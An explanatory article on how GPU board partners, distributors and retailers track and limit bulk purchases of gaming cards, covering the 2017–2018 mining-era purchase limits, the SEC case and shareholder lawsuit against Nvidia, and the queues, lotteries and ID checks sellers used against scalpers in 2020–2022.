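# Distributor and retail controls on bulk purchases of gaming GPUs

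## How a gaming card reaches its buyer, and what each seller knows

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a desktop computer and carries a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Gamers use these calculations to draw moving images, and AI developers use them to train and run neural networks. Distributor and retail controls are the checks that sellers make when they sell a card. A shop may cap the number of cards per customer or look at a driver's licence. A wholesaler may ask a new business customer who owns the business and why it wants two hundred cards. Sellers adopted these controls during the cryptocurrency-mining shortage of 2017 and 2018 to keep some stock for gamers. In October 2023 the United States announced licensing requirements for exports to China, which cover NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, as the company noted in its *2026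 Annual Report* (2026). Some sellers now also use checks at the counter to keep the fastest cards from reaching China.

Where a card ends up matters because a top gaming card is also a fairly cheap AI computer. Nvidia's RTX 5090 went on sale on 30 January 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it's sold twice as many RTX 50 series cards*. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the AI model it can hold. A model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters. At two bytes each, 14 billion parameters fill 28 gigabytes, and developers who compress each one to half a byte can fit about 50 billion. In October 2026 the card usually cost more than $7,000, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026), while a data-centre chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and often comes inside a server that costs far more. Developers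 prefer the data-centre chip for large training runs because it has more memory and much faster links to other chips, but a laboratory that cannot legally buy one can still do a good deal of work on a rack of RTX 5090s. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates sales of AI chips, leaves gaming GPUs out of its Nvidia figures but notes that some AI practitioners use them.

### One RTX 5090, from chip to second owner

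The sales channel is the chain of firms a gaming card passes through between Nvidia and the end user, meaning the person or organisation that finally uses the card. Record-keeping varies from firm to firm, and few firms publish their practices, but ordinary trade paperwork sets a minimum for what they record.

Nvidia designs the graphics chip, a contract factory such as TSMC makes it, and Nvidia sells it to a board partner, a company such as MSI, Asus or Gigabyte that builds and sells the finished card. (Nvidia also sells some cards under its own name.) Nvidia's invoice lists the board partner's name, the number of chips, the price and a delivery address. It has no card serial numbers because the cards haven't been built yet.

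Nvidia's published accounts are less detailed than its invoices. In NVIDIA's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to those accounts, board partners and distributors are "direct customers", and anyone who buys through them is an indirect customer. Nvidia assigns revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. It therefore counts revenue from a chip sold to MSI as Taiwanese, wherever the card is eventually used. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe, but it gave no such estimate for gaming cards.

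At the board partner's factory, workers mount the chip on a board with memory, power circuits and a cooler. The company puts a unique serial number on the card and its box, mainly to handle warranty claims. It can also record which serial numbers went into each carton and which distributor bought the carton. Nvidia cannot see that record unless the partner shares it.

A distributor is a wholesaler that buys cards from board partners by the carton or pallet, stores them in a warehouse and sells them to shops, system builders (firms that assemble complete PCs) and resellers (businesses of any kind that buy cards or computers to sell on). Because it usually sells on credit, it knows its immediate customers' company names, tax or registration numbers, delivery addresses and payment histories. It may know nothing about who buys from those customers. It also has a commercial reason to keep its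 customer list private, since a supplier with the list could bypass the distributor and sell direct. The chain often includes more firms than one wholesaler and one shop. NVIDIA told investors that many of its indirect customers buy through several system integrators, distributors and other intermediaries. Each extra firm adds another set of private records that an investigator would need to trace a card.

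A shop's record of a sale depends on how the buyer pays. A buyer who pays cash at a counter can leave with a receipt that has no name on it. An online order produces a name, an email address, a delivery address and a payment-card record, and a store account links several orders together. Some shops also scan the serial number at the till to stop people returning an old card in a new box. Normally, only the shop and its payment company see any of this. Micro Center, an American computer chain, began collecting more in autumn 2026. TechSpot, relying on a customer's Reddit post, described a form for the buyer's name, phone number and photo ID, plus a scan of the driver's licence that connects the name to the purchase.

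That customer had bought a complete PC with an RTX 5090, which is the other way a card leaves the channel. A system builder installs the card in a computer that has its own serial number. The customer's invoice may then list one computer and no graphics card. TechSpot found that a whole PC often cost less than the card alone, so a person who wanted only the cards could sensibly buy PCs and take the cards out. A seller who limits and records only boxed cards will miss cards bought this way.

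After the sale, the board partner can learn who has the card only if the buyer registers the warranty or makes a claim on it, which provides a serial number, a name and a country. Registration is usually voluntary. Unlike a gamer with a broken fan, a broker who plans to ship the card abroad has no reason to contact the board partner, so warranty records are least complete for the cards that matter most to export enforcement.

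The first owner may later resell the card. If they use an online marketplace, the marketplace has two account names and perhaps a shipping address. If they meet the buyer in person and take cash, nobody has a record of the sale. Cards and whole PCs are also sold on the grey market, which is trade in genuine goods outside the maker's authorised channel and may or may not be illegal. MSI described RTX 5090s that turned up in China as "unauthorized parallel imports", in a statement that heise online quoted in *MSI*. That description means the cards arrived outside MSI's own distribution, but it doesn't show which firm or person took them there.

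### Sales into the channel and sales to end users

The trade counts both sales into the channel, when a maker sells to a board partner or a distributor, and sales to end users. Makers know about the first kind in detail because they issue the invoices. For the second, they depend on distributors' and shops' reports, which typically give the number of units but not the buyers' names.

Suppose a board partner sells 10,000 RTX 5090s to distributors in March. By the end of the month, the distributors have sold 6,000 to shops, and the shops have sold 3,000 of those. The board partner has booked 10,000 sales, but 7,000 cards are still in warehouses and stockrooms. If shops report their sales to the partner, it can correct for that. But say a reseller bought 500 of the 3,000 and exported them. The shops' records would still show 3,000 sales, and the partner would assume that all 3,000 cards went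 to end users.

In its filings, Nvidia lists the stock held by distributors and other channel partners among the reasons it overestimates or underestimates demand, and adds that resale online and on the grey market makes forecasting harder. It says it cannot estimate "with any reasonable degree of precision" how much past or present demand for its products came from cryptocurrency miners, and it uses nearly the same words about AI. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to find out, since the end of a mining boom floods the market with used cards. If it cannot put a figure on a use that took up a noticeable share of its output, it is unlikely to notice from sales totals alone that a few thousand cards are going to the wrong country.

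The market statistics have the same gap, because a quarter's shipments reflect changes in sellers' stocks as well as demand from buyers. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) passed on a warning from the hardware site 3D Center that the quarterly figures quoted in the press count shipments to card makers, so a good quarter may only mean that card makers were stocking up ahead of a memory shortage. Shipments normally rise in the third quarter, by 13.6% on a ten-year average, as PC makers and shops prepare for the holidays. In the third quarter of 2026 they fell by 9.9%, Peddie (2026) reported in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*. Higher memory costs had pushed up prices, and gamers and system builders had already bought early to avoid the increases. PC makers also had reason to hold back because they had rebuilt their stocks in the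 second quarter.

### How many cards there are

Jon Peddie Research, an analyst firm, publishes the market-size estimates that most of the press uses. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, estimated desktop graphics card shipments at 44.8 million for 2025 and 11.2 million for the third quarter of 2026, and forecast a decline to 33.6 million a year by 2028. These totals cover every brand and price class.

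The shipment figures are estimates, and the firm revises them. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* (2026) reported 11.8 million cards for the first quarter of 2026. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026) reported 12.5 million for the second quarter, a rise of 10%, which implies a first quarter of only about 11.4 million. PC Gamer noted that the firm had also added 400,000 units to its count for Nvidia's rival AMD in the last quarter of 2025, lifting AMD's share from 5% to 8%.

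There is no reliable public figure for the high-end share. Peddie's free summaries divide the market by chip maker but not by price class, which may appear in the paid report. Nvidia reported gaming revenue of $16.0 billion for the year to January 2026 but did not split it by model, and its public accounts have since become less detailed. TweakTown observed that the results for the second quarter of fiscal 2027 gave $7.2 billion for a category named "Edge Computing" and no gaming figure.

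The nearest substitute for shipment figures is a survey of gamers' computers by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Tom's Hardware's *Linux usage hits an all-time high in Steam Hardware Survey* reported that in late 2025 the RTX 5080, one step below the RTX 5090, was in 0.96% of the machines surveyed, against 2.12% for the cheaper RTX 5070. This suggests expensive cards are a small minority among gamers. But the survey is a poor guide to shipments, because it covers old computers as well as new ones and would miss cards in AI servers, which don't run Steam.

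One per cent of the 2025 market is 448,000 cards. A smuggling ring that moved 10,000 cards in a year would account for about 0.02% of shipments, one-fortieth of the correction to AMD's figure for a single quarter. Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or country that the export rules do not allow without a licence. It can be large enough to worry a government but too small to show up in market data, so anyone who wants to find it has to look at individual sales.

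### Rationing and end-use control

Sellers have used much the same tools for rationing, which determines how many cards each buyer gets, and for end-use control, which concerns where the cards go and who uses them.

A shop can ration cards with information it already has, because it only needs to know whether the customer or address has bought one before, and the rule is only concerned with the sale itself. End-use control depends on what happens to the card afterwards, possibly years later and in another country, and at the time of sale the seller has little to go on beyond the buyer's word. The two controls can also give opposite results for the same purchase. A university that wants 200 cards for a teaching laboratory breaks any rationing rule but raises no export problem. A hundred people who each buy one card for the same broker may satisfy the rationing rule while every card goes to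 China. Spreading orders over many people, accounts or shops to get round a limit is called split purchasing.

Shops and distributors also have different incentives. In a shortage, rationing costs a shop almost nothing, because the next person in the queue will buy any card it refuses to sell to someone else. But a distributor that turns away a doubtful order for 500 cards may lose the sale to a less careful competitor.

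| Control | Main job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase limit | Rationing | A shop sells one RTX 5090 per household. |
| Identity check | Either | A clerk scans the buyer's driver's licence before the sale. |
| End-use declaration | End-use control | The buyer signs a statement that the card will stay in the United States. |
| Serial-number record | End-use control | The shop stores the number on the box with the receipt, so that investigators can match a card found abroad to a sale. |
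| Report of large orders | End-use control | A distributor notifies the board partner of any order above 100 cards. |
| Know-your-customer (KYC) check | End-use control | A distributor establishes who owns a new business customer and what it will do with 200 cards. |
| Reseller audit | End-use control | After the sale, a board partner's staff compare a reseller's stock and invoices with what it told them. |

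An identity check is useful only in combination with another control. It can stop one person from getting around a purchase limit by using two email addresses, or give investigators a name to follow up when a buyer has signed a declaration. Micro Center may be using it for both purposes. It has a no-export form, and TechSpot reports that two customers claimed online that the chain refuses to sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who has ever bought one. KYC checks depend more on judgement, because the seller has to look for red flags, which are signs that it should ask more questions before selling. One example is an order for several hundred gaming cards from a month-old company with no website.

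Each control also needs someone who can apply it. A shop meets the buyer but sees only its own sales, so it cannot tell whether the same person has also bought cards elsewhere. A distributor sees bigger orders but rarely meets an end user. A board partner can write audit rights into its contracts with authorised distributors and resellers, but a trader who buys at retail and resells has signed no such contract.

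## 2017–2018: the first purchase limits, aimed at cryptocurrency miners

Some cryptocurrencies reward people called miners for running the calculations that verify transactions. The more calculations miners run, the more new coins they can expect to earn. In 2017 the main coin mined on graphics cards was Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. A GPU mines Ether hundreds of times faster than a home computer's main processor. Ether rose from under $10 on 1 January 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022).

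When the price of a coin rises, a mining card pays for itself sooner. Suppose a $450 card earns $4 of Ether a day and uses $1 of electricity, so the miner recovers its cost in 150 days. If Ether doubles, the card earns $8 a day and the miner recovers the cost in about 64 days. The miner could even pay a shop $900 for the card and break even in 129 days, sooner than before Ether doubled. Gamers get no such return, so they stop buying as prices rise. Miners also had good reason to buy in bulk, since income grows with the number of cards and one cheap computer can run half a dozen of them. If Ether falls far enough, a card earns less than its electricity costs, and miners stop buying and sell the cards they have.

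In February 2018 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that mining had helped push stocks of gaming cards in the sales channel below their usual level. In May the chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that miners had bought a lot of Nvidia's GPUs and driven prices up, leaving many gamers unable to buy new cards. Both statements later became evidence in a shareholder lawsuit, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026) quotes them.

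### Two cards at the normal price, $10,000 for a third

Shops responded by limiting purchases, usually to one or two cards per customer. In January 2018 Nvidia recommended that retailers put gamers ahead of miners, but each shop decided how to respond. Most shops bought their cards from distributors or board partners, so Nvidia had little direct control over them.

Micro Center discouraged bulk purchases with a high price instead of a flat cap. According to TechPowerUp's *MicroCenter Starts Limiting GPU Orders per Customer*, a customer could buy two Nvidia or AMD cards at the normal price, but the chain's website showed a price of $10,000 for each additional card. TechPowerUp first reported this as the real price, then corrected its story to call it a deterrent.

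In practice, anyone who wanted three or more cards needed a senior employee's approval. The shop and the customer then agreed on a price based on how many cards the customer wanted and how many the shop had. A local branch told TechPowerUp that this price was certainly not $10,000 a card.

The $10,000 figure therefore mostly made large buyers talk to a manager. The manager could ask what the cards were for and sell ten to a university laboratory, which a flat cap would have treated the same as a miner. But TechPowerUp's account doesn't mention buyers having to show any proof, so a miner could presumably claim to be a laboratory. A manager with a full stockroom also had little reason to turn down a good offer, because the rule was meant to protect scarce stock.

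TechPowerUp's reporter thought the rule was probably easy to get round, and readers soon listed ways to do it: open more accounts, have cards sent to neighbours, or simply buy from two shops. One reader claimed to have bought 24 GTX 1060 cards, a mid-range Nvidia model, from Micro Center just before the policy began. At two cards an order, the same purchase would have taken twelve orders. That is a nuisance, but a mining business could pay people to put up with it. Another reader thought the nuisance was worth having anyway, because it might slow a buyer who wanted twenty cards for long enough to let some gamers get one. These are anonymous comments, and they don't show how many cards the limits actually saved for gamers. (In the shortage that began in 2020, shops turned to lotteries and stricter limits.)

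In a further comment, a reader reported that Micro Center priced an Intel processor the same way, at $289 for one, $449 each for two and $10,000 each for three. Ether miners had no use for processors in bulk, so if the comment is right, the chain was probably also discouraging resellers and other bulk buyers.

### A separate card for miners

In 2017 Nvidia launched processors designed for mining and marketed them to large mining operations. The SEC found that senior managers wanted to capture miners' demand while protecting the supply of cards for gamers. Nvidia counted sales of its GeForce gaming cards as gaming revenue and put sales of the mining processors in a different category, along with chips for PC makers.

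Hardly anyone but miners would want a mining card, so Nvidia could count sales of them precisely. It reported about $150 million for the quarter to July 2017, $70 million for the next quarter and $289 million for the quarter to April 2018. But miners did not have to buy these cards. Huang told analysts in August 2018 that some miners had been unable to get them and had bought at retail instead, and that this had probably happened "a great deal".

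Sales of mining cards were therefore a poor guide to how much miners were buying overall. Those sales fell by more than half between the quarters ending in July and October 2017. Over the same period, stock analysts' highest estimates of miners' share of gaming revenue rose from 12.6% to 19.2%, according to figures that Nvidia's expert witness compiled for the lawsuit. Other analysts' estimates were much lower, so the rise is only suggestive.

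### The SEC's findings

Investors wanted to know who was buying the gaming cards because demand from miners, unlike demand from gamers, would probably disappear if the price of Ether fell. Gaming brought in more than half of Nvidia's $9.714 billion revenue for the year to January 2018. Gaming revenue grew 52% year over year in the quarter to July 2017 and 25% in the quarter to October. In its reports for those two quarters, Nvidia said that mining had contributed significantly to the category that included its mining cards, but did not mention mining as a cause of the growth in gaming.

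In May 2022, the SEC found that Nvidia had information linking the growth in its gaming card sales to cryptocurrency mining. Some of its sales staff, particularly in China, had reported what they believed were large increases in miners' demand for gaming cards. Nvidia could not track which gaming cards went to miners, or when, but staff estimates based on various assumptions indicated that mining was a significant factor in the growth. The SEC's order does not give figures for these estimates.

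The SEC concluded that Nvidia's reports were misleading because they disclosed the effect of mining on one part of the business but not on gaming, which gave investors the impression that gaming was largely unaffected. It also found that Nvidia lacked adequate procedures for getting such information into its reports. Nvidia first named mining as a significant factor in gaming growth in its February 2018 annual report.

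The SEC (2022) announced that Nvidia would pay a $5.5 million penalty, about 0.06% of that year's revenue, and had agreed to an order against further violations. Nvidia neither admitted nor denied the findings. The antifraud provisions the SEC applied cover negligence as well as deliberate deception, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone at Nvidia meant to mislead investors.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

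The shareholders who sued in December 2018 had a harder case to make, because they alleged that Nvidia and three of its officers had knowingly or recklessly hidden the company's dependence on miners (Fletcher, 2023, writing for the federal appeals court in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*). One of the main statements they challenged was Huang's answer to an analyst in August 2017. He had said that mining cards served the large majority of miners' demand, and that there were still "small miners that buy GeForces here and there".

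According to the shareholders, almost two-thirds of Nvidia's revenue from miners came from GeForce cards and was counted as gaming revenue. Atkins (2023), in *Split 9th Circ. Revives Nvidia Investors' $1B Crypto Sales Suit*, put the alleged understatement at more than $1 billion. Gupta Wessler (2024), the law firm that represented the shareholders at the Supreme Court, cited a Royal Bank of Canada assessment that Nvidia had hidden at least $1.35 billion of mining-related sales. No court adopted any of these sums as a finding.

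By the last stage of the case, Nvidia's main defence was that investors already knew about the sales to miners. Its executives had said several times that some gaming cards were going to miners, though they called the amount difficult to quantify. Its expert found analysts who had put the miners' share of gaming revenue as high as 25.3% for the quarter to January 2018. The shareholders' expert replied that those analysts' average estimate was well below Nvidia's own unpublished estimates. The judge gave little weight to the revenue estimates either side had picked out, and said it was no surprise that some analysts had guessed low, since the demand was so hard to estimate.

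The two sides also drew different conclusions from Nvidia's internal data, partly because they added up different periods. Kress had told investors in May 2018 that Nvidia had met most of the miners' demand with its mining cards and kept the vast majority of its gaming cards for gamers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California compared this with an internal estimate of how much GeForce revenue came from mining in the quarter to April 2018. The figures are blacked out in the public version of the ruling, but the judge found that they supported Kress, so the estimate for GeForce sales to miners must have been below the $289 million in mining-card sales. The shareholders' expert had added up the four quarters from May 2017 to April 2018. Both could be right if miners relied on gaming cards for most of the boom and switched to mining cards near its end. The judge made these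 findings only to decide whether the shareholders could sue as a group.

The case took more than seven years to get that far. The district court dismissed it in 2020 and again in 2021, the second time because the shareholders had not given enough reason to think the executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. A divided appeals court revived the claims against Nvidia and Huang in August 2023, but not those against Kress and another executive.

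The appeals judges disagreed about how much outsiders can infer without a company's sales records. The shareholders had relied on an outside firm's estimate of how many cards miners bought. *Ninth Circuit Revives "Crypto Mining" Securities Fraud Suit Against NVIDIA*, an account by Kessler Topaz, one of the shareholders' law firms, quotes the majority's reasoning that experts can be credible at this early stage without internal data, because plaintiffs cannot demand such data until a case goes ahead. Atkins reported that the dissenting judge called the estimate a "post hoc analysis" and thought the majority had weakened the standard for bringing a fraud claim.

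Nvidia took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in November 2024. A month later the justices dropped the case without ruling on it, in a one-sentence decision that gives no reasons (*NVIDIA Corporation v. E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB*, 2024). Mann (2024), in *Supreme Court dismisses NVIDIA’s securities fraud appeal*, was not surprised, since the justices had repeatedly complained during the hearing that the dispute depended too much on its particular facts.

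That left the appeals court's decision in force, and in March 2026 the district court allowed the shareholders to proceed as a group. In September both sides accepted a mediator's proposal to settle for $290 million, according to BLB&G's *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a case summary by the shareholders' lead law firm. They signed the agreement on 24 November 2026. Nvidia denies wrongdoing and said its insurers would pay most of the money, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit*. The settlement still needs the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a first hearing for 4 February 2027. If he approves it, no trial will decide whether Huang's statements were false.

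### How well Nvidia could tell miners from gamers

The SEC's findings and the lawsuit show in unusual detail what a chip maker can learn from its own sales channel. Nvidia could roughly estimate miners' total purchases from sales staff's reports, exact figures for the mining cards, and the public price of Ether, which rose along with demand. Miners were also buying enough cards to affect the revenue of Nvidia's largest business, which must have made them easier to notice.

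Kress may well have been right that the amount was difficult to quantify, but the SEC's case did not depend on a precise number. Nvidia only had to tell investors that mining was a significant factor, which it could do with a rough estimate.

A rough estimate did not help with individual buyers, whose names did not appear on Nvidia's invoices to board partners. Some buyers were also both gamers and miners. Huang pointed out in August 2018 that a gamer could mine while asleep, which made it hard to say why that person had bought the card. Even a buyer who honestly told a shop what the card was for could have started using it differently within a week.

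In the same conversation with analysts, Huang called Nvidia "masters at managing our channel" and predicted that the surplus cards held by distributors and shops would sell during the back-to-school season. Nvidia's own inventory had just grown from $797 million to $1.09 billion in one quarter. In November, Kress told investors that the stock left over from the mining boom was selling more slowly than expected and that card prices had been slow to fall. Nvidia cut its revenue forecast and took a $57 million charge for older chips and components. According to the shareholders, its shares fell 28.5% in two trading days.

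The shareholders argued that the surplus proved Huang had not mastered the sales channel. The surplus is weaker evidence than they claimed, because a company can know exactly who bought its cards last year and still misjudge how quickly gamers will buy the cards miners no longer want.

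## 2020–2022: queues, lotteries and one card per customer

In September 2020 Nvidia began selling its RTX 30 series, with list prices of $699 for the RTX 3080 and $1,499 for the faster RTX 3090. Shops sold out almost immediately and stayed short of cards for well over a year. Lockdowns had increased demand for gaming hardware while the pandemic strained supply, and by early 2021 miners were buying heavily again. Resellers, whom gamers called scalpers, bought cards at list price and sold them at a profit. Many used bots that watched shops' websites and placed orders automatically. A bot could complete dozens of purchases before a human shopper finished one, according to TechRadar's *Newegg introduces new lottery system for scarce PS5s, RTX 3080s, and more*.

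The per-customer caps of 2017 and 2018 did little to stop a program that could order under fifty names. Between 2020 and 2022, sellers used queues and draws to remove the advantage of speed, and they tried harder to identify repeat buyers. Their success depended on what proof of identity they accepted, since a second email account is much easier to get than a second driver's licence.

### EVGA's queue

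EVGA, a board partner that also sold cards through its own website, replaced its ordinary checkout with a queue on 6 October 2020. Customers signed up for notifications on a card's page, and EVGA recorded the time. When stock arrived, EVGA emailed them private purchase links in sign-up order. Anyone who did not buy within five hours, later extended to 20, lost the card to the next person, according to a company representative (EVGA_JacobF, 2020, *EVGA.com 30 Series Queue System*). A fast bot gained nothing when new stock came in, because the links went to people who had signed up weeks or months earlier.

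EVGA identified customers by their accounts, and an account needed only an email address, so someone with five addresses could try to take five places in the queue. EVGA did not announce a text-message check to catch bots at checkout until October 2021.

Customers could also buy several cards without breaking any rule, because the limit was one card per part number. Board partners sell the same Nvidia chip in several versions with different coolers and speeds, and each version has its own part number. Two days after the queue opened, a buyer pointed out on EVGA's forum that an early customer who had signed up for all five versions of the RTX 3080 might receive five offers before most people received one (*Queue system potential major flaw clarification*, 2020).

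EVGA tried to fix this a year later. On 4 October 2021, it put every account in its queue that had not yet bought an RTX 30 card ahead of those that had. Wilson (2021), in *EVGA Will Give Queue Priority To Gamers*, thought this effectively limited each account to one card, since EVGA would almost never run out of people still waiting for their first.

The change had an immediate effect on at least one customer. *New EVGA.com Notification Checkout Process* (enewt, 2021) quotes a message from a buyer who had been waiting since 17 September 2020, received a first offer that day and bought the card. The buyer was surprised that people who already had several cards were complaining on the forum. This is one person's account, but it is unusually direct evidence that a limit changed who got a card.

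EVGA withdrew the rule the next day because customers objected to changing the terms for people already in the queue. Instead, it told customers to keep two notifications each and drop the rest.

In January 2022 EVGA began a new queue for later products, which ranked customers by a loyalty score. Customers earned most of their points by registering EVGA products bought from authorised resellers and uploading the invoices. Within each tier, customers who hadn't bought an RTX 30 card from EVGA's website came before those who had. New accounts started with no points, which put them near the back of the queue. This limited what resellers could gain by opening many accounts, but it disadvantaged gamers who had never bought anything from EVGA just as much.

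The score also gave customers a reason to link their names to serial numbers, and few have one when registration only provides a warranty. But second-hand products earned no points, and if several people registered the same serial number, only the first owner to upload an invoice received credit. A customer could therefore register a card and sell it the next day, and the new owner would gain no points by telling EVGA about the sale.

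### The Newegg Shuffle

Newegg, an American online shop, introduced a lottery called the Newegg Shuffle in early 2021. Customers logged in during a window of a few hours and selected the products they wanted. Newegg then drew names at random and emailed the winners. Winners at first had two hours to buy, but had three and a half hours by the time Newegg described the system in a February press release.

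A customer who entered the draw in the last minute had the same chance as one who entered in the first, so a bot gained nothing from its speed here either. Extra accounts, however, greatly improved the odds. Suppose 100,000 people enter a draw for 500 cards. Someone with one account has a 0.5% chance of winning, while someone with 200 accounts can expect about one card in every draw, unless Newegg notices that the accounts are linked.

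Newegg said it had taken steps to exclude people with multiple accounts, and that it banned the IP addresses of anyone it suspected of using bots. It did not explain how it matched accounts. A shop can look for accounts that share a delivery address or payment card, but this also catches housemates and misses groups of friends who each use their own address and card.

Even the official rules let one person win repeatedly. In its current FAQ, updated in September 2025, Newegg allows each customer one successful selection per event and says past wins don't reduce later chances. If the same rules applied in 2021, the limit reset with each draw, and Newegg held draws on most weekdays. One Tom's Hardware reader claimed to have won four times.

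Newegg told PCMag that about 100,000 people entered each draw of its Shuffle lottery. Tom's Hardware's *Your Odds of Winning Newegg Shuffle Are Just 0.01%* (2021) based its headline figure on that number. The figure would be right if ten people won each draw, but Newegg offered many products at once and may have had dozens of each. A Tom's Hardware editor who entered close to 150 draws, choosing every item each time, won four times, or in about 2.7% of draws. Three of the four wins were for bundles that cost well over $2,000.

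Newegg's lottery, the Shuffle, often offered cards only in bundles with a motherboard, monitor or other product that the winner might not want. This may have discouraged some resellers by reducing their profit. Tom's Hardware found in April 2021 that cards in the Shuffle often cost more than the same cards on eBay. But one winner reported that a bundle of an RTX 3060 and a monitor cost several hundred dollars less than the card alone on eBay, so resellers could still profit from some bundles. Where bundles did remove the profit, gamers paid Newegg roughly what they would have paid a scalper.

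Buyers could also bypass the Shuffle through a loophole in Newegg's mobile app. TechRadar's *Newegg Shuffle loophole discovered by 11-year-old who bought an RTX 3090 GPU* reported that a boy in Florida had used a different feature of the app to buy the card without entering the draw. His family bought only one and left the rest for other people, but a reseller would have had good reason to keep the loophole secret and go on buying. Newegg closed it, stopped later orders and said that it had sold only a small number of cards this way.

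### Tickets and memberships at Best Buy

On 3 June 2021, the American electronics chain Best Buy sold the new RTX 3080 Ti only in selected shops, where staff handed out tickets from 7:30 in the morning to people waiting outside. Each shop had as many tickets as cards, so everyone with a ticket could buy one, according to PC Gamer's *Best Buy has figured out the best way*. The chain repeated the system in July and August with more models. In August it allowed each customer only one card, whatever the model, according to Ridley (2021) in *A massive restock of Nvidia RTX 30-series GPUs is happening*. This stopped customers from buying one of each model, which EVGA's limit per part number had allowed.

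The limit required buyers to attend in person, which excluded bots. Since shops handed out tickets at the same local time, one person could hardly collect two in a morning. A reseller could still bring friends or pay strangers to queue. The July sale rules quoted by Tom's Hardware mention no ID check that would have let staff recognise repeat buyers from earlier sales.

Nvidia (2021) promoted the August sale as a way to beat bots by putting cards "straight into the hands of gamers". The ticket queue could keep out bots, but a miner or reseller who arrived early enough got the same ticket as a gamer, and staff could not tell them apart.

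In February 2022 Best Buy limited online sales of its whole RTX 30 range to members of its Totaltech programme, which cost $199 a year and included technical support and a longer return period. Hill (2022) reported in *Best Buy Locks Nvidia RTX GPUs Behind Obscene $200 Paywall* that the cards were gone four hours later. Hill thought the membership requirement had made them last a bit longer than usual.

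A membership fee discourages people from opening many accounts by making each one more expensive, but it also adds the most per card for someone who buys only one. A gamer who joined only to buy an RTX 3080 at $699 paid $898 in all, while a reseller who bought at several sales could spread the fee over several cards and recover it from customers. Digital Trends' *Best Buy's GPU price gouging marks a worrying trend* (2022) called the policy a cash grab and argued that Best Buy, unlike its rivals, could not blame rising costs because it had an exclusive arrangement to sell Nvidia's own cards at list price.

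### Micro Center and the driver's licence

Micro Center had the strictest identity check of the four. By mid-2021 its shops had signs limiting customers to one graphics card every 30 days, and staff recorded a driver's licence or other government-issued ID with each purchase.

Micro Center at first served customers in the order they arrived, but people camped outside, and resellers paid others to stand in line and buy for them. It therefore switched to a raffle, according to an employee's 2021 posts in a forum thread now titled *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs*. On mornings when a shop had cards, customers scanned a code there, usually between 9:00 and 9:30, and entered their details on a website. Software checked these against the chain's purchase records and excluded anyone who had bought a card in the past month. Winners received text messages from about 9:45. They had ten minutes to collect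 a voucher and had to show a state-issued licence or identity card, according to Micro Center's *Random Selection Process and FAQ*. Employees could not buy the cards.

Raffles made it less profitable for resellers to hire people to buy cards. A reseller who paid $699 for an RTX 3080 and sold it for $1,300 made about $600 before fees. With a first-come queue, the reseller could pay someone $100 to arrive early and keep $500. If one person in five won a raffle, the reseller had to pay an average of five people $100 each to get one card, which left $100.

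Shops did not announce deliveries in advance, so customers drove for two or three hours without knowing whether there would be any cards. Some complained that nobody with a weekday job could take part. Several asked for online entry and a day to collect the card, but staff replied that longer collection times would make the system easier for resellers to exploit.

Micro Center's signs set the limit per customer, but in July 2021 an employee described it as one card per house. A family with four adults could buy four cards a month under the per-customer rule, while a per-house rule might make a student wait because a flatmate had bought one. Most American driving licences show an address, so staff could have enforced either rule, though some addresses would have been out of date.

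The remaining way around the limit was to have other people buy cards using their own ID. Thubron, in *Retailers are taking more steps to stop graphics card scalpers*, mentioned friends and relatives doing this for resellers. Kotaku's *It's Not That Hard Keeping Big Resellers Away From Graphics Cards* accepted that nothing would stop this, or stop one person from reselling one card, but argued that each extra step made it harder to collect dozens or hundreds. That seems right for a shop like Micro Center, where a reseller would need 100 willing people to buy 100 cards a month. Most of them would want to be paid, and any of them might keep the card.

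### Bills against purchasing bots

Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed banning the bots. The British bill would have prohibited "the automated purchase and resale of games consoles and computer components", though Thubron doubted at the time that it would lead to anything. In the United States, members of Congress introduced the Stopping Grinch Bots Act in late 2021. A 2016 law already banned using bots to get round limits on ticket purchases, and the act would have extended that ban to other goods sold online. Neither bill became law during the shortage.

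Even a well-enforced ban would not have stopped much of the resale trade. It would not have covered an EVGA customer who signed up by hand for five versions of a card, or a reseller's relative who used their own driver's licence as identification to buy one.

### Resellers, miners and sales by the pallet

The most detailed resale figures come from Michael Driscoll, who counted completed sales on the resale sites eBay and StockX. By early 2021 he had found 49,580 RTX 30 cards that had sold for a total of $61.5 million (Thubron, 2021, *Scalpers sold over 53,000 new Nvidia/AMD cards worth $65 million*), or about $1,240 each. He estimated that resellers made $15.2 million in profit, roughly $300 a card, and that eBay, PayPal and StockX collected another $6.8 million in fees. Most models sold for 1.4 to 2 times their list price. The RTX 3080 had the largest markup, with a median eBay price of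 $1,300.

Driscoll acknowledged that relying on eBay was a weakness, according to PCWorld. People also sold cards through local classified ads and private deals, so the total number of resales was higher than the number on eBay.

Miners seem to have taken far more cards than resellers. Jon Peddie Research estimated that about 700,000 high-end and mid-range cards, worth around $500 million, went to miners and speculators in the first quarter of 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). This was 14 times Driscoll's count of resold RTX 30 cards, which covered a longer period. The two numbers may overlap because some miners bought from resellers.

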